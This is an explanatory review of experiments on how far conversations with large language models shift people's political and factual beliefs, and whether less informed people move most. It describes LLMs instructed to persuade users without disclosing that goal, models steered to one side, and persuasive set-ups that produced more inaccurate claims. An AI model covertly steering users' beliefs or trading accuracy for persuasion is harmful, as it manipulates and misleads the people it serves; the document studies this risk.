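# Do AI answers shift beliefs most among people who know least?

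## What is being measured when an AI answer shifts a belief?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text in reply to text. People use chatbots to look up facts and to think through medical, financial and political questions, and a growing number of experiments show that a conversation with one can change what a person believes. Many assume that the change is largest in people who know least about the subject. If so, the people most open to influence are also the least able to notice a hidden slant, meaning a bias in a model's answers that the user hasn't been told about. Whether the assumption is true depends a good deal on what counts as a shift and as knowledge, and the experiments differ on both.

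### The standard experiment

Most of this research follows one design. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used it on the largest scale, in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant first received a randomly chosen political statement, such as that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated their support for the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. Most were then randomly assigned to talk with an LLM instructed to persuade them of the statement without revealing that goal. A control group talked with an LLM about a non-political topic, such as dogs, cats or office work. Everyone then answered the same three questions again.

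The persuasive effect is the persuasion group's average final rating minus the control group's. The ratings from before the conversation only make that estimate more precise.

Survey answers can change for reasons that have nothing to do with argument, so the distance each person moved doesn't measure persuasion alone. Someone who carelessly clicks on 95 will probably give a lower number the second time, whatever happens in between. The problem is worse when the model always argues against the participant's opening position, because any drift back towards the middle then looks like persuasion. This was the case for almost everyone in the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Orchinik and Rand say that their before-and-after changes are not clean causal estimates. But they randomised who received a warning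 about AI persuasion, so the comparison between warned and unwarned participants is sound.

The choice of control conversation also matters. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group talked to a chatbot about travel. Half of the experiment's policy topics concerned how chatbots deal with people, so merely using a chatbot might have changed participants' views on those topics. Because both groups used one, that influence cancels out when they are compared.

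The size of the measured shift also depends on the comparison group. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had American participants talk with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and no group had an unrelated conversation for comparison. The difference between the two groups therefore combines a shift towards Harris with a shift towards Trump. If the two shifts are equally large, the difference is twice what a comparison with an unrelated conversation would show.

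Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, did not measure participants' beliefs at the start. Participants considered four policy proposals, had a three-minute chat about some of them, and then chose "Support" or "Oppose". Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so comparing their final answers is valid, though less precise. More importantly, the experiment separated steered models, which were instructed to argue one side, from the same models answering normally. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes a similar separation in spoken conversations about feminism. Two groups talked to an LLM with opposite fixed positions, another talked to an LLM with no assigned stance, and a control group recorded their own views without any LLM. Much of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from steered models, but ordinary users mostly talk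 to unsteered ones.

All these designs measure susceptibility, or how far people's beliefs shift after they read a slanted answer. They don't measure exposure, or how often people encounter such answers in ordinary use, because researchers paid the participants to discuss politics with a chatbot.

### Facts, policies and points

A belief about a fact, such as whether a vaccine causes an illness or how many people moved to a country last year, can be right or wrong. An attitude to a policy also depends on values, so two people who agree on every figure about carbon emissions can still disagree about whether reaching zero is worth the sacrifice. The questions that Hackenburg and colleagues asked measure some of both, since "this policy would have good consequences" is partly a forecast.

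The difference between factual beliefs and attitudes matters for any claim about knowledge. Someone who already knows the correct figure has little to learn from an accurate answer, but knowledge can't settle a question of values. Researchers can also say whether a factual belief moved towards the truth, while for an attitude they can report only how far it moved and in which direction. Orchinik and Rand, who studied contested political issues, caution that their results may not apply to factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

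Studies report effects in percentage points or in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely opinions are spread. Suppose that 100 people talk to a slanted LLM about a new tax and 100 others talk about dogs. Afterwards, the dog group rates the tax at 50 on average and the tax group rates it at 56, so the effect is 6 percentage points. If the SD of the ratings is 30 points, the same effect is 6/30, or 0.2 SD. Using SDs makes it possible to compare studies with different scales, such as the 11-point scale in *The AI's Poker Face*. But an effect in SDs also depends on how varied the sample's opinions are. If people mostly agreed with each other and the SD was 15, the same 6 points would be 0.4 SD.

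Now suppose the researchers ask for a plain yes or no, and 48 people in the dog group support the tax against 52 in the tax group. They would report an effect of 4 percentage points, meaning the difference in the share of people who support the tax. Someone who moves from 20 to 40 on the scale raises the average a lot without changing the number of supporters, whereas a move from 49 to 51 may add one. Hackenburg and colleagues report points on a scale and Aldahoul and colleagues report shares of people, so one cannot rank their results by size.

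### What "knowing less" can mean

At least four different things are called prior knowledge. One is topic knowledge, or what a person knows about the subject being discussed. The obvious way to measure it is a quiz before the conversation, but quizzes take time and each topic needs its own, which is impractical for an experiment with 707 political issues. It is quicker to have participants rate themselves. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people rated their own familiarity with universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football or weight-loss drugs. Such ratings mix knowledge with confidence, so someone who has read one article on basic income may rate themselves higher than an economist who knows how much remains unsettled.

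Political knowledge is what a person knows about politics in general. Hackenburg and colleagues tested it with two multiple-choice questions, which asked how many members the UK Parliament has and how often voters elect them. This is a real test, but a very short one. Each question had four options, so a participant who guessed both times had a 44% chance of getting at least one right. Knowing that there are 650 members is also weak evidence of what somebody knows about housing or defence.

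Many studies don't test knowledge and instead measure interest in politics or news use. Aldahoul and colleagues asked which kinds of news participants had used in the past 24 hours, and how closely they followed "government and public affairs". But a person can watch the television news every evening and retain little of it, and a tax lawyer may know tax policy well but have little interest in elections. Interest also tends to come with firm opinions and party loyalty, so if interested people change their beliefs less, their knowledge may have nothing to do with it.

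AI knowledge means understanding how AI systems work and fail, including that someone can instruct a model to take a side. Studies usually substitute a self-rating or frequency of use, which Aldahoul and colleagues recorded on a scale from "never" to "very often". But people can use AI every day without knowing how a developer steers a model. Trust in AI is also distinct from knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues measured trust by agreement with a single sentence about generally trusting "new AI technologies like ChatGPT", and people may agree with it because they know a lot about AI or because they know little.

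Attitude strength is how firm or extreme an opinion is before the conversation. Researchers infer it from people's initial ratings or ask them how confident they are and how much the issue matters to them. It often goes together with knowledge, but many people hold strong opinions on subjects they have never studied.

All of these are traits of people, including the self-ratings of "familiarity" just mentioned. Topic familiarity, meaning how well known and widely discussed a subject is in the population, is a trait of the topic. Even to a well-informed voter, a state ballot question on psychedelic drugs is less familiar than a presidential candidate. People may well be easier to persuade on obscure topics than on famous ones, even if less informed people are no easier to persuade than others on any given topic. Comparing people requires many participants, while comparing topics requires many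 topics. An experiment with four policy areas provides little evidence about the effect of familiarity, however many people take part, because the areas differ in many other ways.

### Why differences between people are hard to detect

A moderator is a trait of the person or topic that the size of the persuasive effect varies with. To test whether topic knowledge is a moderator, researchers estimate the effect separately for people who know little and people who know a lot, then subtract one estimate from the other. The result is a difference between two effects, each of which is already a difference between two averages, and every subtraction adds uncertainty.

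In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) calculates how much less precisely a study estimates a moderator than an average effect. Suppose a study has N people, half of them in the persuasion group, and their answers have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect compares two groups of N/2, and its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is 2σ/√N. If the sample is also divided into equal halves by knowledge, the moderator is the difference between the effects in the two halves. It involves four groups of N/4, and its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large.

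In an experiment with 400 people and a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is 2.5 points for the average effect and 5 for the moderator, the difference in effect between less and better informed people. If the true effect is 8.75 points among the less informed and 5.25 among the better informed, the average effect is 7 points, or 2.8 standard errors, and the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual test of statistical significance. The moderator is 3.5 points, only 0.7 of its standard error, so the chance of detecting it is about 10%. Raising that chance to 80% requires cutting the standard error from 5 points to 1.25. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this takes 16 times as many people, or 6,400.

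As Gelman shows, the one study in ten that reaches significance here will overstate the moderator more than threefold on average. In the example, it would report a gap of about 12 points when the true gap is 3.5. Small studies that report a striking difference between informed and uninformed people therefore deserve particular suspicion, and more so if the researchers tried several traits. Aldahoul and colleagues tested six traits, each in three sets of conversations, for eighteen tests in all. Chance alone would produce about one significant result among eighteen tests, and the researchers corrected for this.

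The factor of 16 assumes that the moderator is half as large as the average effect. If the less informed move three times as far as the better informed, the factor falls to 4. If only the less informed move, it falls to 1, so a study big enough to find the average effect is also big enough to find the moderator. (The research-methods blog Data Colada gets 4 for that last case because it starts from a study of the people who do move rather than from the average over everybody.) An experiment of ordinary size can therefore test the claim that persuasion works only on the less informed, but not the milder and more plausible claim that they move somewhat further.

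In practice, the odds of detecting a difference are often worse. If the less informed make up a tenth of the sample instead of half, the standard error of the moderator effect in the example rises from 5 points to more than 8. If the groups are equal in size but a crude quiz puts a quarter of each in the wrong one, the observed gap shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.75, and the necessary sample quadruples again.

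Pooling many small studies is of limited help when the moderator varies between studies rather than within them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compares eight set-ups in which people read a single message with four in which they had a conversation. The estimated difference was −0.048, with a 95% interval from −0.200 to 0.101, which is too wide to show whether one format persuades more than the other.

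### Correlation, cause and room to move

Suppose a very large experiment finds a bigger effect among people who score badly on a quiz. Because the experiment assigned conversations at random, the effect within each group is causal. It did not randomly assign knowledge, though, and people with low scores may also be younger, less interested in politics or less firm in their opinions, any of which could account for the gap. Bansak (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, reserves the term "causal moderation" for cases in which changing the moderator would change the effect, and points out that the conventional comparison does not reliably estimate this. The correlation can still identify whose beliefs shift most, which one needs to know in order to protect them, but it cannot show that teaching them more about the subject would help.

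To show that, researchers have to randomise the trait itself, or something close to it. Orchinik and Rand did this for a small piece of AI knowledge by warning a random part of their sample that models can be "prompted" to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), the treatment group played the part of an LLM in training before encountering a persuasive one. Self-rated AI experience and expertise were only background variables in the analysis. Researchers could also randomise topic knowledge by giving a short factual briefing to a random half of the participants.

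A ceiling effect can create an apparent moderator, because a person who has already answered 100 cannot go higher, however good the argument. When Lin and colleagues asked Americans how likely they were to vote, the median answer before the conversation with a chatbot was already 100%. Among Trump supporters who started below 100, the stated likelihood of voting was 4.0 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot than after talking to the pro-Harris one. Among those who started at 100, the difference was 0.8 points. Most of the gap between these two groups probably reflects the end of the scale rather than the steadfastness of committed voters.

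Hackenburg and colleagues guarded against the problem in their first set of issues by choosing ones with moderate public support. The ceiling is more restrictive with a yes-or-no outcome, since a person who already supports a proposal cannot register more support. When the model argues against the participant's initial answer, the bias is reversed, because someone who starts at 95 on a 0-to-100 scale can move down 95 points, while someone who starts at 50 can move only 50 either way. If well-informed people tend to give more extreme answers, they will seem harder to persuade when the model takes their side and easier to persuade when it opposes them, even if they respond to arguments the same way as everyone else.

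## Why might people who know less move more, and why might they not?

Theories of persuasion disagree about who should move most. Some predict that the least informed will. In line with this view, the political scientist David Broockman told The Ringer in 2024 that it is easier to change people's minds about things they know less about. Americans had by then heard so much about Donald Trump that calling him "weird" was unlikely to change many opinions of him. Other theories favour the moderately informed, and one has well-informed people moving away from the evidence. Another political scientist, with a large body of experiments, holds that everybody moves by about the same amount.

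### Weighing an answer against what one already believes

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability for calculating how much new evidence should change a belief. In *Misperceptions about Perceptual Bias*, Gerber and Green (1999) apply it to a voter judging how honest a politician is. They represent the voter's best guess, and the uncertainty around it, as a bell curve. News about the politician is uncertain too, though a thorough investigation may leave almost no doubt, while a few rumours leave a lot. The voter's new best guess is a weighted average of the old guess and the news, with more weight on whichever is more certain.

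Gerber and Green write the formula with variances. It is simpler with precisions, a precision being 1 divided by the variance. Let t₀ be the precision of the prior belief, or how firm it is, and let t₁ be the precision that the person attributes to the AI's answer, or how much weight they give it. Then:

shift = t₁ / (t₀ + t₁) × (signal − prior)

The prior is what the person believed beforehand, and the signal is the value the AI argues for. Suppose two people believe that a drug helps 40 patients in 100, and a chatbot tells them it helps 80. Both give the chatbot a weight of 1. One is a novice who is mostly guessing, so t₀ is 1 and the novice moves half of the 40-point distance, or 20 points, to 60. The other has read several trials of the drug, so t₀ is 4 and this person moves a fifth of the distance, or 8 points, to 48.

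Trust in the chatbot determines t₁, the weight a person gives it. If both people trust it more and give it a weight of 4, the novice moves 32 points and the informed person 20. If they distrust it and give it a weight of 0.25, the novice moves 8 points and the informed person just over 2. So an informed person with high trust moves as far as a novice with ordinary trust (20 points), and a distrustful novice moves only as far as an informed person with ordinary trust (8 points). A study that compares people by knowledge alone could find a large gap, no gap or a reversed one, depending on how trust varies with knowledge in its sample.

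The starting point matters as well, since the shift is proportional to the distance between signal and prior. If the informed person had started at 10 and the novice at 60, the informed person would have moved 14 points and the novice 10. There is some sign of this in the political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, where the average effect was 9.4 percentage points overall but 15.2 among participants who disagreed with the statement at the outset. (Those participants also had more room on the scale, so the comparison doesn't isolate the distance.)

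A more basic problem is that t₀ represents how firmly people hold a belief, not how much they know. Under the formula, people who know little are easy to move only if they realize they know little, and how often they do is an empirical question.

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) shows that Bayes' rule can accommodate a shift of any size in either direction, given suitable assumptions about what people expect to read. He imagines a sceptic who thinks there is a 1% chance that climate change is real, and who then reads a scientific report that the earth is warming. The sceptic thinks scientists would write such a report with 99% probability if climate change were real and with 98% probability if it weren't, so even a perfect Bayesian's belief would rise only from 1% to 1.01%. Researchers can therefore test the model only if they add restrictions, such as that people who know more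 hold firmer beliefs and that everyone trusts the source equally.

The rule describes real people only moderately well. Coppock recounts laboratory studies from the 1960s in which people saw a series of coloured balls and had to work out which of two urns the balls came from. They consistently changed their estimates by less than the rule required. But Bullock, a political scientist, concludes that most partisans, though not Bayesians, react to new information much as Bayesians would.

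### Receiving a message and accepting it

The Bayesian formula assumes that a person has already taken in the evidence. Outside a laboratory many people never do, and those who know least about politics are the most likely to miss a political message. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, therefore treats opinion change as two steps, in which a person first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. The idea is older than that paper. In a later essay, Zaller (2012) lists a 1968 study by the psychologist William McGuire among the sources of the key ideas in his best-known book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*.

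Well-informed people receive more messages, but they are also better at resisting them. According to one of the theory's axioms, reproduced in the course handout *Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings only if they know enough to notice the conflict. For example, a voter who dislikes high taxes can't object to a levy on those grounds unless they realise it is a tax.

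The chance that a message changes somebody's mind is then the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received. With invented numbers for three groups:

| Knowledge | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting | Chance of changing | Chance of changing if everyone receives the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
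| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

In the fourth column, the middle group changes most. People with little knowledge would accept the message but seldom see it, while people with a lot of knowledge see it but reject it. The last column shows the case where researchers pay people to complete a conversation with a chatbot. Reception is then close to 1 for everyone, so only acceptance varies, and the least informed change four times as often as the best informed.

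Chatbots may sway different people most in an experiment than in ordinary life, even if both findings are accurate. Someone who never asks a chatbot about pensions may be very easy to persuade about pensions in a study but quite safe from a slanted chatbot at home. That protection disappears if they start using a chatbot for everyday questions and politics comes up in the answers.

Setting reception to 1 without changing acceptance is a simplification, however. *The RAS Model*, a 2005 conference paper that tests Zaller's theory, agrees that even the least aware should receive a very intense and familiar message. The paper adds that they should then also be able to connect the message with their basic values, which gives them the means to resist it. A chatbot might have the same effect by explaining, in plain language, whom a policy would benefit and who opposes it. If that cut the novices'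 chance of accepting from 0.8 to 0.4, the middle group would again change most.

Reception also involves understanding, which payment can't guarantee. If the novices in the table understand less than three quarters of what the chatbot writes and the other groups understand all of it, the novices' chance of changing drops below 0.6 and the middle group becomes more likely to change than they are. Such a gap in understanding is plausible when the subject is monetary policy and the answers run to several hundred words.

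### Judging the arguments or going by cues

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, is a theory of how much thought people give to a message. People with the motivation and ability to think about a message judge its arguments on their merits, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. People who lack either may still change their minds by the peripheral route, relying on cues such as whether the source seems expert or how many arguments it offers.

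Topic knowledge helps people judge arguments, so who moves further depends on the quality of the argument. Suppose a chatbot defends rent control with one careful study of a city that introduced it. An economist may see how good the study is and move a fair amount, while a novice sees only that the chatbot has mentioned a study. If the chatbot instead offers nine loosely relevant statistics, the novice may be impressed by how many there are, while the economist is unimpressed. On this account, knowledge changes what persuades people but doesn't necessarily make them harder to persuade.

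LLMs complicate the prediction further because their answers can combine sound evidence with persuasive cues. The answers are fluent, confident and full of figures, whether or not the figures are reliable. An experiment that finds novices moving further after such an answer doesn't show whether they learned from the evidence or took the amount of it as a sign of a strong case. The difference should show up later, because under the persuasion model, opinions formed by careful thought should last longer than opinions formed from cues.

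### Resistance among the well informed

Theories of motivated reasoning hold that people sometimes want to reach a particular conclusion, and that knowing a lot about a subject can help them reach it. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, which Gerber and Green recount, opponents of the death penalty were readier to find fault with a study suggesting that it deters crime, and supporters resisted a study suggesting the opposite. The contrary evidence reportedly left people more set in their views. Zaller's work extends the idea to political knowledge. He expects that mainly politically aware people will filter out information that doesn't suit their party.

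Gerber and Green add this kind of bias to the Bayesian formula by shrinking unwelcome news towards a neutral value. If neutral is 50 and a person discounts unwelcome news by half, they treat a signal of 80 as 65. The informed person in the drug example, who has a prior of 40 and a firmness of 4, then moves 5 points instead of 8. But an unbiased person with the same prior and firmness would also move 5 points if they gave the chatbot a weight of about 0.57 instead of 1, so measuring only how far people moved can't show whether they were biased against the news or distrusted the chatbot.

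Motivated reasoning, unlike the other theories, predicts that knowledge protects people only from slant against their own side. An informed supporter of a party has a reason to resist a chatbot that attacks the party, but not one that praises it. Informed people should therefore look more stubborn in an experiment where the chatbot always argues against the participant than in one where it takes either side at random.

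The case for backfire, the most dramatic version of the theory, has held up badly. Backfire means that evidence pushes people further from the position it supports. If this happened to well-informed partisans while everyone else moved towards the evidence, knowledge would matter a great deal. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported in 2006 that students who read arguments about gun control became more extreme, but Coppock points out that the students chose which arguments to read. Supporters of gun control mostly chose arguments for it and opponents chose arguments against it, so both groups may have moved towards what they read. A later study by David Redlawsk and colleagues randomly assigned how much unwelcome information people saw. Small amounts had no clear effect, and larger amounts moved people in the direction of the information.

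Coppock and Andrew Guess also replicated the death-penalty experiment, and none of the experiments in Coppock's book found a backfire. Coppock doesn't rule out that backfire has occurred somewhere, but he cites several later studies as evidence that it is far from the norm, including one by Brendan Nyhan, who had co-written a well-known report of backfire in 2010.

It remains true that people dislike unwelcome evidence, rate it as weaker and spend more effort arguing against it. Coppock stresses that a person can do all of this and still be persuaded a little. A low rating also doesn't prove bias. He gives the example of climate sceptics who expect good studies to find that climate change is a hoax and poor ones to find that it is real. Following Bayes' rule, they would put the chance that a study is good at 0.05% if it finds that climate change is real, and at 51% if it finds the opposite.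 These ratings follow correctly from the sceptics' premises, even though the premises are badly wrong.

Well-informed people could still discount unwelcome arguments enough to move less than others, without moving backwards. The failure to replicate the backfire effect, in which people do move backwards, doesn't rule this out.

### The case for equal movement

Coppock argues that persuasion happens "in parallel", meaning that people start from very different opinions but information moves them in the same direction and by about the same amount. His evidence comes from randomised experiments with newspaper opinion pieces, video advertisements and summaries of research. Typical effects are around 5 percentage points, or 0.1 standard deviations, and are similar for Republicans and Democrats, young and old, and people with more and less education. After ten days, a third to a half of the effect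 remains.

In an experiment that bears directly on knowledge, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby had people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, under which everyone earning above a threshold pays the same percentage of their income. One sample was about 1,000 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. The other was political staff, journalists, lawyers and others who work on or near policy. Republicans and Democrats in both samples moved towards the flat tax by between half a point and a full point on a seven-point scale of support. The article was about a thousand words long and contained little evidence, but it evidently shifted the views of people who work on policy too.

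This is a serious objection to the common assumption, but not a decisive one. Working in policy is only a rough sign of knowing about taxes, and a range from half a point to a full point would allow one group to move twice as far as another. Coppock acknowledges that "about the same" is loose. He calls the strict version of his thesis, in which everyone moves by exactly the same amount, trivially easy to refute, and says that a gap between 3 and 5 points would count as a statistical difference in a large experiment but would rarely matter politically. That may be right for a politician, but the same gap would be substantial to somebody who wants to know which users a slanted chatbot affects most.

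Parallel movement is also compatible with the Bayesian formula. It would occur if informed people's beliefs were only slightly firmer than other people's, or if informed people held firmer beliefs but also gave good arguments more weight.

### How AI persuades

The theories above are mostly about people persuading people. The best evidence on how AI persuades comes from two sets of experiments, and both suggest that it does so through the amount of information in the conversation.

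In their large 2025 experiments on political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the LLMs to one of eight persuasion strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, and presenting facts and evidence. A basic instruction said only to be as persuasive as possible. Presenting facts worked best, with an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appealing to moral values did worse than the basic instruction.

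The researchers then had an LLM count the checkable factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. Its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the link could be weak or nearly perfect. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

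The most persuasive set-ups were also among the less accurate. The automatic fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, the figure was 62% when it was told to present facts and 78% under the other strategies. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told another model to make information up, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained.

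If information is what matters, AI should lose its advantage over people when it can write only as much as they do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with an LLM or a human, without being told which. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000. They moved participants by 8.3 points relative to a control conversation, and AI moved participants 4.6 points further.

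The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers made it write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each reply, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). These restrictions cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. They also lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by nearly 12 points each. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell about half as much.

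These results make the information account plausible, although the restriction changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered. They also suggest that extra claims have diminishing returns. At 0.30 points per claim, 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues, but the Bayesian formula also implies that each new piece of similar evidence adds less than the one before.

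If claims persuade because they are new, people who know less should move more, because more of the claims in a conversation will be new to them. In a conversation with 12 claims, a novice might already know 2 and a well-read person 8. If each new claim moved a person by 0.30 points, the novice would move 3 points on 10 new claims and the well-read person 1.2 points on 4.

The experiments counted how many claims the AI made, but not how many were new to each participant. The nearest measure is how much participants felt they had learned, and in the 2026 experiments inaccurate claims contributed to that feeling as strongly as accurate ones. The link between claims and persuasion also comes from comparing experimental conditions. Participants were persuaded more in conditions where the AI wrote more and gave more facts, which could happen even if every participant responded identically.

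Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations of why the number of claims matters, and these differ in what they imply about the effect of prior knowledge. Each claim may add a little persuasion, in which case novices should move further because they have heard fewer of the claims before. A long list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing, and informed people may be better at recognising a good argument. Or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, as in Petty and Cacioppo's peripheral route. Novices would then move further without having learned anything.

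The follow-up offers only a weak test of that last possibility, because little of AI's or the human persuaders' effect was left by then. Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. If AI had relied more on cues than the humans did, its effect should have faded faster, but it didn't. In the same experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat wider among people who knew less about the issue, but that doesn't show that AI moved them more than it moved people who knew more.

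Evidence on tailoring arguments to individuals gives some support to Coppock's view. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the models information about the participant, in some cases including political knowledge and confidence in the initial opinion. This added only 0.43 points to the effect on average. If informed and uninformed people needed very different arguments, a model that could tell them apart should have become more persuasive than that. But the same arguments could work best on both groups and still persuade one group more than the other.

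Combining the information account with the Bayesian formula gives a testable prediction. When a chatbot makes more claims, the difference in points between how far novices and informed people move should grow, but the ratio should shrink. In the earlier example, the novice and the informed person both start at 40. If each claim is an independent signal of 80 with a weight of 0.02, twelve claims, about as many as the restricted AI made, move the novice 8 points and the informed person 2. Thirty-seven claims, as many as the unrestricted AI made, move them 17 and 6. The difference in points roughly doubles, but the novice now moves 2.7 times as far as the informed person instead of 3.4 times.

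## Do less informed people move more in the experiments?

Several large experiments have recorded participants' political interest, news use, education or political knowledge. None has established that less informed people's beliefs shift more, but most of this evidence is not about knowledge itself, and the estimates are imprecise. An experiment of the usual size might miss a difference between two groups even if one shifted twice as much as the other.

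### Steered and unsteered models

Aldahoul and colleagues tested, among other things, whether the persuasive power of LLMs is "confined to the least informed". They recruited 1,523 Americans through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 610 identified as Democrats, 550 as Republicans and 363 as independents. Each participant considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned participants either to discuss the proposal with an LLM for three minutes before answering a question about it or to answer straight away. This produced 6,072 answers.

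The researchers had already asked 43 LLMs dozens of survey questions about policy and compared their answers with those of American voters. The same model could answer like a liberal on one topic and a conservative on another, so the researchers chose models for each topic separately, from the liberal and conservative ends of the range. On gun control, for example, the conservative-leaning models included Grok 4.3 and the liberal-leaning ones included GPT-4o.

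Some participants talked to a model with a gentle instruction to argue for the side it leaned towards. Others talked to unsteered versions of the same models, which were told only to stay on topic and otherwise behave normally. In a neutral condition, a model presented both sides. Participants did not know which model they were talking to or whether it had a side.

The main results are odds ratios. If support for a proposal rises from 50% to 60%, the odds of support rise from 1 to 1.5, which is an odds ratio of 1.5. Here, a ratio above 1 means that participants moved towards the model's side. For unsteered models the ratio was 0.98 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.17), or −0.2 percentage points. Steering added 10.6 points and worked in both the conservative and liberal directions. The neutral conversations had no detectable effect.

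The result for unsteered models is fairly informative because the smallest effect the researchers considered meaningful, a ratio of about 1.56 set before they collected the data, is well outside the interval. A model's lean in survey answers may hardly come through in a three-minute chat, which could explain the result. Conversations with unsteered models ended on the side that the model's survey answers favoured 50% of the time, compared with 60% for steered models.

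A trait that makes people easier to persuade should show up mainly in the steered conversations. The unsteered conversations had no average effect, so they could have moved one group towards the model only if they also moved another group away from it.

### Interest, news and familiarity with AI

Aldahoul and colleagues named six possible moderators in advance, including trust in LLMs, familiarity with LLMs, belief that LLMs are politically neutral, interest in politics and breadth of news use. After correction for multiple tests, none of these five was a significant moderator in the steered conversations, the unsteered ones or both together. The researchers conclude that the persuasive effect "is not restricted to the least informed respondents".

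That conclusion goes further than the measures allow. None of the five traits is factual knowledge, and breadth of news use only counts the kinds of news a person has recently used. The analysis used education only as a background variable to make the estimates more precise, so the published results don't show whether graduates moved less than other people.

Before the correction, political interest was significantly related to how much people moved, but in opposite directions in the two conditions. More interested people moved less in steered conversations, where each additional standard deviation of interest multiplied the odds ratio by 0.76 (p = .049). They moved more in unsteered conversations, where it multiplied the ratio by 1.23 (p = .038).

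The researchers regard both signals as noise, which is hard to dispute for the unsteered conversations. Those had no effect on average, so a multiplier of 1.23 implies that people with little interest in politics moved away from the model's side, which no theory of persuasion gives much reason to expect. If chance can produce a signal of this size in one condition, it can also do so in the other.

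Still, the steered result is in the direction the common assumption predicts, and it isn't small. The average effect of steered models was about 10 percentage points. By a rough conversion from odds ratios, people one standard deviation below the average in interest moved about 13 points, and people one standard deviation above it moved about 8. The odds ratio and its p-value imply a 95% interval from about 0.58 to just under 1. At the lower end, the less interested people would have moved about 15 points and the more interested about 6. This is weak evidence that interest matters, and it gives no support to the claim that interest makes no difference.

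Combining the two conditions doesn't settle the question, because opposite signals cancel out. The researchers also deliberately assigned more conversations to unsteered models than to steered ones, to measure the unsteered models' average effect precisely. Most of the persuasion conversations in the combined analysis were therefore with models that had no persuasive effect on average, which dilutes any differences between people who talked to steered models.

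Participants also didn't have to say anything, and in 391 cases they let the three minutes run out without sending a message. The main analysis rightly keeps these cases, since dropping them could make the groups no longer comparable. But if people with little interest in politics are more likely to stay silent in a conversation about taxes, they will seem harder to persuade than they would be if they took part. Leaving out the silent cases raised the overall odds ratio, for steered and unsteered models combined, from 1.48 to 1.58.

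### Arguments against one's own party

The only factor that remained significant after the correction was whether the model argued against the participant's own party. Participants moved less when it did, by 6.1 percentage points (odds ratio 0.51, 95% interval 0.31 to 0.83). Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted that people would move equally in both cases, and their pilot study had pointed the other way. The result remained significant only in the combined analysis, not among steered or unsteered conversations alone. Aldahoul and colleagues call it "a reversal to be replicated rather than an established moderator".

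Their caution seems right, because another large experiment points in the opposite direction. In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots promoting one candidate changed candidate preferences mainly among supporters of the other. Among people who already supported the promoted candidate, the chatbots mainly raised the stated likelihood of voting.

Ceiling effects may explain part of the American election result, since committed supporters had little room to move further towards their own candidate. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, where people could only support or oppose a proposal, ceiling effects should also have made people look more responsive to the other party's arguments. They were less responsive, which counts slightly in favour of the result.

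Party matters to the question about knowledge because Zaller claims that politically aware people are the ones who filter out arguments against their own side. To test this, researchers would have to check whether the gap in persuasion between friendly and hostile arguments is larger among informed people than among uninformed ones. That is a difference between two moderator effects, and with groups of equal size, its standard error is about four times that of the average effect. The party result averages over informed and uninformed participants, so it doesn't show which group resisted.

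### Causal forests in Canada and Poland

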